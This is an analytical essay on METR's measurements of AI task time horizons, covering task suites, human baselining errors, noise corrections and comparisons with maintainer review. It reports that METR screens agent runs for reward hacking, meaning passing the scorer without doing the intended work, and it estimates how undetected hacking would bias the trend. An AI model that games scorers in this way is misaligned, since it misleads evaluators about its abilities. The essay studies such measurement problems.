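METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks are less than twice that long. Claude Mythos was the last point on the TH1.1 chart. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon, although it gives limited staff time as a general reason for such gaps.

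### Dropping the public tasks

About 15% of TH1.1 is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Since AI companies could have trained on these, METR also calculated horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one RE-Bench problem, and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86%, and from 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. RE-Bench problems involve optimizing things like the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 also does well at optimization in other tests.

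METR's researcher therefore thought the scores were probably legitimate, and that the drop showed how much a few tasks can matter. RE-Bench makes up 2% of the suite's tasks. But its eight-hour tasks are long enough to affect the newest models' results most, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at them.

The table below shows how the doubling time changes with four values for the horizon of Opus 4.6. The middle column gives the doubling time from a line fitted to Opus 4.6 and the six models listed earlier, which span almost three years. The last column uses only o3 and Opus 4.6, released less than ten months apart. The results are approximate because the horizons for the other models are METR's January values, which predate the March correction.

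| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since March 2023 | Doubling time since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 141 days | 212 days |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 137 days | 161 days |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 132 days | 115 days |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 116 days | 59 days |

Dropping the public tasks reduces the model's horizon by 40% but increases the three-year doubling time by only 4%. Even at the extremes of the interval, the three-year doubling time stays between 116 and 141 days, whereas the doubling time over the shorter period ranges from two to seven months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which suggested that progress had sped up. But Lee points out that the measurement could not show whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

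### The longer suite of November 2026

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive to build and to time. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also need experienced people who could set aside several weeks, and many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

METR released a new version of its chart in November 2026, with the report by Kinniment and colleagues on AI abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of the open-ended tasks require judgement and have no answer that a program can check. Faisal's *AI Can Now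 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Longer tasks mainly affect the horizons of the newest models. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should pass only about 7% of 40-hour tasks, so failing nearly all of them barely changes its horizon. For a model near the old ceiling, the same tasks provide the failures that the fit was missing. They therefore give a much better upper limit on the newest horizons, but any peculiarity of the new tasks, including an error in their estimated times, shifts those horizons and leaves the older models' almost unchanged.

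A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, is only 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, where METR's old measurements became unreliable. If the estimated times for the new tasks were double the true times, a measured 40-hour horizon would really be 20 hours, and most of the apparent growth beyond the old ceiling would disappear. But the same error would make the doubling time only about 11% too short if growth were measured from GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon in March 2023.

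The change of suite also makes it hard to compare the new trend with the old one. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months on TH2, compared with 4.3 months (131 days) on TH1.1 for models since 2023. Progress may have accelerated, but the new suite could also explain the drop, since the January revision shortened the doubling time by even more (34 days), mostly by re-measuring existing models.

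## Measuring how long each task takes a human

Most of the human times behind TH2 are estimates, but METR began by timing people. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. One of the paper's authors told abstractapplic, an HCAST contributor, that baselining cost over $150,000. Even so, only a few people tried each task, and nearly half of the attempts outside SWAA failed.

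### How METR times a task

The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, who rejects the whole measurement in *Against the METR graph*, adds details from METR's paper on HCAST. METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and 140 of them made 563 attempts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully.

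Nguyen and Fithian say each task usually gets about four attempts. A baseliner gets the same written instructions and automatic scoring as an AI agent. On HCAST tasks with graded scores, the baseliner works towards a target score, which is also the pass mark for agents. According to abstractapplic, baseliners are constantly watched, may drop a task if they are making no progress, and usually have to stop after eight hours.

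METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long tasks take humans. On SWAA, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 did. In a note for METR, Kwa writes that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post that compares AI and human success rates, reports that METR plays down the human rates because baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If someone loses interest and quits after three hours, those three hours are a poor measure of the task's length.

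They still contain some information, because the task would have taken that person more than three hours. Survival analysis, a method developed for medical studies in which some patients outlive the study, can use such partial observations. Kwa agrees that using this method would lengthen the human times.

The loss is greatest for long tasks. abstractapplic imagines one task that takes people between one and ten hours and another that takes between one and 100 hours, with all durations equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, and METR would record about four hours for each, although the true geometric means are 4.7 and 39 hours. But only about 7% of attempts at the longer task would succeed in time, so METR would often have no successful attempt and would have to estimate the task's length.

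METR's geometric mean also gives shorter times than an ordinary mean would. If three people take two, three and 12 hours, the geometric mean is 4.2 hours and the ordinary mean is 5.7. Kwa calculates that ordinary means would make the human times about 25% longer. This would hardly change the doubling time, because most tasks would lengthen by a similar factor. Tasks with few successful attempts would lengthen less, since the two means are identical when only one attempt succeeded, but the difference is only about a third of a doubling.

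### When METR estimates instead

If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also sets aside measured times it considers invalid, for instance because there were too few successes. The original suite had 21 estimated tasks. TH1.1 has about 66 (29% of its tasks), including 26 of the long ones that matter most for the newest models.

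abstractapplic distrusts the estimates more than the measurements, partly from experience. No baseliner completed abstractapplic's own task, so METR's main evidence was the number of hours reported by a playtester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both of them earned more if that number was higher. abstractapplic says that both were honest, but that the incentive to exaggerate was there for every contributor. METR's data also gives the easy version of the task 18 hours and the hard version ten, which can't be right.

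In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR measured the error in these times by comparing different people's successful times on the same tasks. It found that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, which is the geometric mean time that a very large number of baseliners would produce. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7.

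METR checked the estimates on tasks where a researcher had written one down before baseliners succeeded. On these tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the baseliners' times. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore take a human anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

Errors this large are tolerable if they are independent, because the average of 26 estimates would then typically be off by only about 20%. But if METR's researchers share a habit of guessing high on long tasks, averaging more estimates won't remove the bias. METR's check can't rule this out, because it uses only tasks that somebody finished, and the tasks that depend on estimates are mostly ones nobody finished.

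### Which errors change the doubling time

A constant error leaves the doubling time alone. To see what an error that grows with length does, suppose that

recorded time = c × (true time)ᵏ

If k is 1, this is the constant error again. If k is above 1, long tasks are exaggerated more than short ones, and if it is below 1, less. An agent that passes half of the tasks with true length h still passes half of those same tasks after METR labels them with the wrong times, so its recorded horizon is c × hᵏ. Taking logarithms gives

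log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂(c) + k × log₂(h)

The term log₂(c) is the same for every model, so it has no effect on growth. But k multiplies every doubling of the true horizon, and so

measured doubling time = true doubling time / k

In the formula b/r, the slope b has become b/k and the monthly improvement r is unchanged.

k is far from 1 only if the error grows a great deal with task length. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks are correct and the exaggeration grows steadily until a task that really takes 17 hours is recorded as taking 34. True lengths then cover ten doublings and recorded lengths cover 11, so k is 1.1, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 144 days. Kwa defends the long-run trend in this way, arguing that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error correlated with length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

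An error confined to the longest tasks mainly distorts the recent trend. Suppose that the true horizon doubles every four months throughout, that recorded times are correct up to one hour, and that every task of eight hours or more is recorded at twice its true length:

| | True horizon | Recorded horizon | True doublings that year | Recorded doublings that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | | |
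| End of year 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 | 3 |
| End of year 2 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 3 | 4 |
| End of year 3 | 64 hours | 128 hours | 3 | 3 |

In the second year the measured doubling time falls from four months to three, although the pace of progress hasn't changed. In the third year it returns to four months, because every recorded horizon from then on is too long by the same factor. A forecaster who extended the second year's pace would overestimate the horizons that follow.

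Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, raised this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR systematically over- or underestimated how long they take, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up that year.

Errors in the human times for long tasks can change the measured doubling time a lot. On TH1.1, the published horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days. If METR overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, so that the 320 minutes should have been 160, and the 60 minutes was correct, there were only 1.4 doublings, or one every 193 days. This is close to the long-run trend of 196 days, so that error would be enough to explain the whole acceleration between the two models. If METR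 instead underestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, the true doubling time was only 80 days.

The task times may be wrong in both directions. The eight-hour limit and the discarded failures make measured times too short for hard tasks, while pay tied to reported hours could make estimates too long. abstractapplic thinks these errors together make progress look faster than it is, because measured tasks tend to be easier and estimated tasks harder. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect.

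### Testing how much the errors matter

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, drawn from the spread of actual baseline times, and refitting the trend 10,000 times. The forecast changed very little. This is strong evidence that independent errors have little effect on the forecast, but the test does not cover errors that the long tasks share.

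abstractapplic tried dropping the estimated tasks altogether. The trend still pointed to AI doing month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if fitted only to models since GPT-4o. This surprised abstractapplic, who suggested that METR's estimates might be better than they looked, or that most estimated tasks were so hard that AI failed them whatever their recorded length. The second explanation comes with a warning, which abstractapplic also gave: the estimates would start to matter once models could pass those tasks. By early 2026 Cotra was citing the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason for the extra noise in the newest horizons.

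Even independent errors in task lengths can bias the measured horizons of the strongest models upward. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high. A task listed at 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 48-hour one, because METR's suite has few 48-hour tasks. An agent that passes an overestimated task gets credit for a longer task than it completed. In the middle of the range, overestimates and underestimates roughly balance.

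METR estimates the size of this bias in two ways in its note on modelling assumptions. The simpler way is to cap every task at eight hours, because several tasks surely take at least that long. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and older models' by less. If only Opus 4.6's horizon were cut by 15%, the doubling time measured from o3 would rise from 115 days to about 126.

The other way is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't remove the noise from its human times, but it can add more and watch what happens:

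1. At each of several levels of added noise, METR made 200 altered copies of the data. Tasks with estimated lengths received more noise than tasks that people had completed, and SWAA tasks received none.
2. It refitted the horizons on every copy and fitted a curve showing how they changed as the noise increased.
3. It extended that curve backwards, past the real data, to the point where there would be no noise at all.

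For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that adding as much noise again would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average, and that removing the same amount would shorten it by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5.

Correcting only Opus 4.6 raises the doubling time from 132 days to about 136 on the seven-model line since March 2023, and from 115 days to about 154 when measured from o3 to Opus 4.6. So noise in the human times could explain a good part of a recent acceleration while barely changing a three-year trend.

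The correction is very uncertain. Adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes lengthened the horizon by 150%, and METR can't rule out any true reduction from zero to 60%. The size of the correction also depends on the curve. With one slope for all models, SIMEX shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, but the corrected horizon was almost the same as with the other fit because the single-slope fit gives a shorter horizon before correction.

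ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the trend. It accounted for the small number of attempts per task and for tasks on which nobody succeeded. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changed the doubling time.

The increases range from 28 to 47%. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, the trend would gain only 0.2 of a doubling. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, so this would shorten the doubling time between them by 3%.

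ErnestScribbler asks METR for data on whether harder tasks went to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR did assign tasks this way, the recorded times for the harder tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. In the formula, k would then be below 1, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. In this reanalysis, two people typically differ in speed by a factor of 2.3. If the people on the longest tasks were faster by that factor than those on tasks of a few minutes, the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would be 7.7 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 16% shorter.

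### The case against the baseliners

Witkin argues that the human times are worthless because about three successful attempts per task, by people from METR's own network, cannot represent software engineers in general. Witkin adds that paying people by the hour rewards them for working slowly, and that METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact.

Witkin is right that most baseliners had no financial reason to hurry, unless they had better uses for their time. Under the bonus rules Witkin quotes, everyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person also got their full rate multiplied by that average. Someone with a one in four chance of being fastest could give up the speed bonus and make up the expected loss in wages by taking a quarter longer. Wages and bonuses both grow in proportion to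 the length of the task, so the incentive to stretch the work is about the same for short tasks and long ones. Padding of that kind lengthens the horizons but doesn't change the doubling time.

Unfamiliarity with the work is a more serious problem. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintain the code. Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, perhaps greatly, citing as an example a five-hour task that an engineer with the right expertise might finish in one hour.

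METR answers that a time horizon always depends on which humans it is measured against. On those internal issues, the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A newcomer is the better comparison for an agent that also starts with no knowledge of the code. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners, and says consistency mattered most.

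Consistent timing gives a reliable doubling time only if expertise speeds up short and long tasks by the same factor, and Witkin doubts that it does. Very short tasks can't get much shorter, while an expert may save hours on a long one. If he is right, a sample with more experts would narrow the range of task times and lengthen the measured doubling time.

Witkin gives no figure for this, but one can be calculated from his example. If experts are five times as fast on five-hour tasks and no faster on tasks of a few seconds, the trend since 2019 loses 2.3 of its 13.2 doublings, and the doubling time rises from 196 days to about 238. If experts are also no faster on tasks of a few minutes, the doubling time since 2023 rises from 131 days to about 204.

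However, some of Witkin's evidence suggests a shorter doubling time. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin rightly cites this as proof that the recorded times are inflated, but this overhead inflates the times for short tasks most. If it takes up half the recorded time on tasks of a few minutes and almost none on tasks of several hours, removing it adds one doubling to the growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and shortens the doubling time by 13%.

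Witkin correctly points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about human times, and he expected intervals for the human times themselves to be enormous. ErnestScribbler's figure of 14% is much smaller, but it covers only chance differences in who attempted each task, not a bias shared by everyone METR recruited.

### A benchmark where familiarity halved the doubling time

The choice of human can greatly change the measured doubling time, as SWE-bench Verified shows. For each of its 500 real problems from public software projects, annotators estimated how long an engineer would take after already spending a few hours getting to know the code. They sorted the problems into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Using these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days for models from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's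 own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days.

When METR's contractors tried some of the problems, they took longer than the annotators had estimated, and the gap was proportionally largest for the easiest problems. Time spent learning the code would explain this if newcomers need about the same amount for every problem. Suppose they need 20 minutes. A fix that takes five minutes for someone who knows the code then takes a newcomer 25, and one that takes 80 minutes takes a newcomer 100. If an agent's horizon grows from the easier fix to the harder one, it doubles four times on the annotators' scale but only twice on the newcomer's. The doubling time is therefore half as long on the annotators' scale, which is about the difference Kwa and colleagues found.

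In the power law, k is about 2 here, well above the 1.1 of the earlier example. The error has such a large effect because a fixed 20 minutes was large relative to the short horizons of that period, and because the trend covered only about a year. Kwa and colleagues suggest the annotators' times as a possible explanation for the gap, and faster progress on a well-known public benchmark may account for part of it.

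Either scale is reasonable, since an employer might care about the maintainer's time or the newcomer's, but the two give different doubling times for the same AI results. The argument that an error in human times only relabels the vertical axis therefore fails when the error is a fixed number of minutes.

### Inferring human times from AI results

If timing people is so expensive and uncertain, one alternative is to work out how long a task would take them from how AI models perform on it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, combine METR's 170 original tasks with four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems. They use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, from nothing but right and wrong answers. For each model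 and task,

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

A task's discrimination is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This step doesn't use human times. A task is difficult if only strong models pass it, and a model has high ability if it passes difficult tasks.

The resulting scale has no natural units, so Liu and colleagues calibrate it on METR's tasks, for which they have human times. They fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of human time from difficulty. Difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. They can then use this line to estimate a human time for any task in the other benchmarks, and a horizon for any model.

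On Cybench, where the time of the first human solver is known, 92% of the predictions were between half and double that time, although the test left out tasks no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched the annotators' time bands better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every six months, which Liu and colleagues present as independent validation of METR's trend.

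BRIDGE is only partly independent of METR's estimate because it is calibrated on METR's human times, so any error that grows with task length carries over in full. If METR's times have a k of 1.1, so do the times that BRIDGE predicts, and its doubling time is too short by the same proportion. The method does reduce random error, because one badly timed task hardly shifts a line fitted through 170.

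The argument for using a straight line is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues reason that ability rises steadily with calendar time, that METR found the logarithm of the horizon rising steadily too, and that ability must therefore be proportional to the logarithm of human time. This assumes the exponential trend that the method is then said to confirm. The close fit on METR's tasks is better support for the straight line, because it doesn't depend on release dates. BRIDGE estimates ability without any human times, so it can show independently that ability has risen steadily, but not how many hours of human work that rise corresponds to.

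The doubling time also depends on whether human time is predicted from difficulty or difficulty from human time. Liu and colleagues predict how long a task takes people from its difficulty, whereas METR's horizon depends on how difficult tasks of a given length are for AI. The two approaches give different lines because difficulty and human time are imperfectly related. With 81% of the variation explained, the line for METR's approach is steeper by a factor of 1/0.81. Applying that line to the same model abilities would shorten BRIDGE's doubling time from six months to just under five.

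## The reliance on software tasks that can be scored automatically

Almost all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and its method limits which tasks it can use within those fields. Each task must be self-contained, with instructions and files that include everything a newcomer needs. It must also have a clear definition of success and a result that a program can check. METR calls such tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work, which usually involves other people and results that no algorithm can score.

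Kwa and colleagues list further differences, which Witkin quotes. None of the tasks involves another autonomous agent, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Few penalize a single mistake, partly because including more tasks that do would have made timing people more expensive.

### How METR runs and scores an agent

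METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. In each run the agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

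After the runs, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out may look weaker than it is. It also looks for reward hacking, which means passing the scorer without doing the intended work. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

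Undetected reward hacking would shorten the measured doubling time if newer models did more of it. In the toy suite of fifteen doublings, each 6.7 points of score correspond to one doubling. If undetected reward hacking added 3.3 points to the newest model's score and nothing to GPT-4's, the newest model's horizon would be half a doubling too long. Over the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, this would make the doubling time 7% too short. Converting graded scores into passes and failures seems to matter less. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, o3 still lay above the long-run trend.

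### A shorter horizon or slower growth

People who object to METR's choice of tasks often merge two claims. Horizons may be longer on clean tasks than on ordinary work, and they may also grow faster there. The formula for the success curve keeps these apart. Suppose that ordinary work lowers every agent's log-odds of success by m, compared with a clean task of the same human time. Then

log₂(h) = (a − m) / b

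A penalty of m shortens every horizon by m/b doublings, but the doubling time is still b/r. With a slope b of 0.6, a penalty of 1.7 divides every horizon by about seven.

Now suppose that the penalty itself grows by g each month, because models improve faster on clean tasks. On ordinary work,

doubling time = b / (r − g) months

The 131-day doubling time on TH1.1 corresponds to b = 0.6 and r = 0.14. If g is 0.07, the horizon on ordinary work doubles every 8.6 months instead of every 4.3. Even if the two horizons start out equal, they differ by a factor of seven after two years. A sevenfold gap on a single date could therefore come from a fixed penalty or from ordinary work improving at half the pace, and only repeated measurements can distinguish the two.

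### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers can merge or reject. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the results with tests that were hidden from the agent and that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR then read one attempt per issue and judged whether the code could be merged as it stood.

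The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. This is close to the pass rate of about 44% expected for tasks of that length, given the agent's one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. But none of the 15 attempts that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

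METR did not calculate a horizon from these reviews, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from them. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would fail 15 times in a row about one time in 20. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was at most 18% on tasks averaging 1.3 hours, its horizon on mergeable code was at most about 14 minutes, less than a quarter of its published horizon.

The code still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the attempts that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job. These estimates are rough and came from METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers. Large, mature projects also have stricter standards than much other software, and METR used a basic scaffold with little tuning.

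In March, METR (2026) did a larger study with better judges. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated that rate as a full score and scaled the models' results to match. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

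METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | By automatic tests (minutes) | By maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR estimates that the overstatement is roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study doesn't show that the model was incapable of better work, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

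METR warns against concluding from the same table that growth is slower under the maintainers, although the table seems to show this. From the first model to the last, about 15 months apart, the horizon doubles 3.6 times by the tests and twice by the maintainers' decisions, which gives doubling times of about four and eight months. METR's trend lines give a doubling time 9.8 months longer for the maintainers than for the tests, but the 95% interval runs from two months shorter to 158 months longer. All five of the maintainers' horizons are under 15 minutes, within the benchmark's shortest time band, so they depend on extending the curve past nearly all the data.

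METR's comparison of plain scores isn't much more conclusive. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

The gap between a model's test score and its score from maintainers can also widen in percentage points while the penalty in log-odds stays constant. If the test score rises from 30% to 70% and the score from maintainers is always one unit of log-odds lower, the score from maintainers rises from 14% to 46%. It gains 32 points instead of 40, but the doubling time is the same on both measures.

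### Messier tasks in METR's own suite

METR checked from the start whether growth differed between tasks within its suite. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that are common in hard real-world work, such as whether a task is novel, limits some resource or has an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, the models did worse on the messier ones. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, they found that performance had improved at a similar pace in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

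This is the most direct evidence that clean tasks raise the horizon without speeding up its growth, but even the messier half of the tasks was fairly clean. Each task got one point for each messiness factor present. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring and involved no other agents.

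The comparison also has too few tasks to rule out a moderate difference. Each half has about 52 tasks whose lengths span 11 doublings, or roughly five tasks per doubling. The formula used for the toy suite gives an uncertainty of about 0.8 doublings in the growth between two models within one half. From GPT-4 to o3, the horizon doubled about four times. If it had doubled four times on the less messy tasks and three times on the messier ones, the doubling time would have been a third longer on the messier tasks, but that difference would have been hard to tell from chance.

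Witkin draws a much harsher conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he considers more realistic, and he argues that this should have been METR's main result. His argument has some merit as a judgment of how capable models were in early 2025, although success rates also depend on how long the tasks in each half are. But he leaves out that models improved at a similar pace on both halves, which is the finding relevant to the doubling time.

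Witkin also objects that the tasks may be contaminated, meaning that their solutions may be in the models' training data. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite to the HCAST paper and found 11 with public solutions and another ten whose tasks are public. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination. He counted families, which differ in size, so the share of tasks could be higher or lower.

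Contamination could make growth look faster if newer models have memorized more of the task solutions. METR's later check on private tasks changed most horizons by no more than 10%, which is evidence against a large effect. But a private task can still have a solution online, so the check may not have removed every contaminated task.

In a comment on the essay in Transformer, an online publication about AI, one reader wrote that the graph clearly contains some information and that critics should predict concretely how far it will generalize. This reader recalled that some sceptics had expected the exponential trend to fail outside software, and thought METR's later measurements in other fields had probably proved them wrong. Another reader accepted much of the criticism of the vertical axis but cared more that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

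Witkin answered that the graph should not change people's views at all, which goes too far. Low success on messy tasks lowers the level of the horizon, but the growth rate would be worthless only if a flaw affected new models much more than old ones.

### Training on what a program can check

The way developers now train models could be such a flaw. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that worked. This method has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

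METR's tasks can be scored automatically, as this training requires. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment. He says it would be hard for METR to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training problems.

In the formula, training on checkable problems raises r more on checkable tasks than on other work, so the penalty m grows. This should mostly affect models released since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. The messiness comparison ended with o3 in April 2025, so it covers only the start of this period and provides little evidence about the effects of later training.

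*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, offers some support for the argument. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and Epoch's own general index. The best description was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Epoch notes that all three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

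The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused on this setting in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

WeirdML doesn't fit the argument about checkable tasks well, because a program scores it too. The contrast in Epoch's data is between kinds of problem that developers have trained for and a kind they haven't. That suggests METR's growth rate may be too high even for some work that a program can check. None of Epoch's four measures covers work that no program can check, so they don't show how fast models have improved at it.

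There are also reasons to expect agents to improve as quickly on other work. In 2025, METR saw its agents make decent though incomplete progress on softer goals such as documentation, and thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. If language models can judge such work reliably, developers can also train on it, using those judgements as rewards. The penalty m would then stay fixed or shrink. With horizons doubling every 4.3 months, a constant sevenfold gap amounts to a delay of about a year.

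The post *METR Time Horizons* starts from the same cause but predicts that growth on METR's own tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power and can't keep expanding so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time reported for TH2 in November 2026 shows no slowdown so far, though the change of task suite makes it harder to compare with earlier figures.

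### Judgement tasks and work inside AI companies

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published the new horizons together with tests of work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests that are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did it less well than people.

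These results show that current models are weak on open-ended tasks, even as their horizons on checkable tasks reached about a working week. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Neither result gives a growth rate, and a complete failure doesn't give a horizon either. If a later model designs a few useful evaluations, that will at least show progress. It would also help to know how often METR's researchers find evaluations designed by other people useful, because that would show how strict the researchers are. In the pull request study, the maintainers' strictness could be judged from their 68% acceptance rate for human work.

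AI companies' records of their own work could provide a more continuous measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch's general index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

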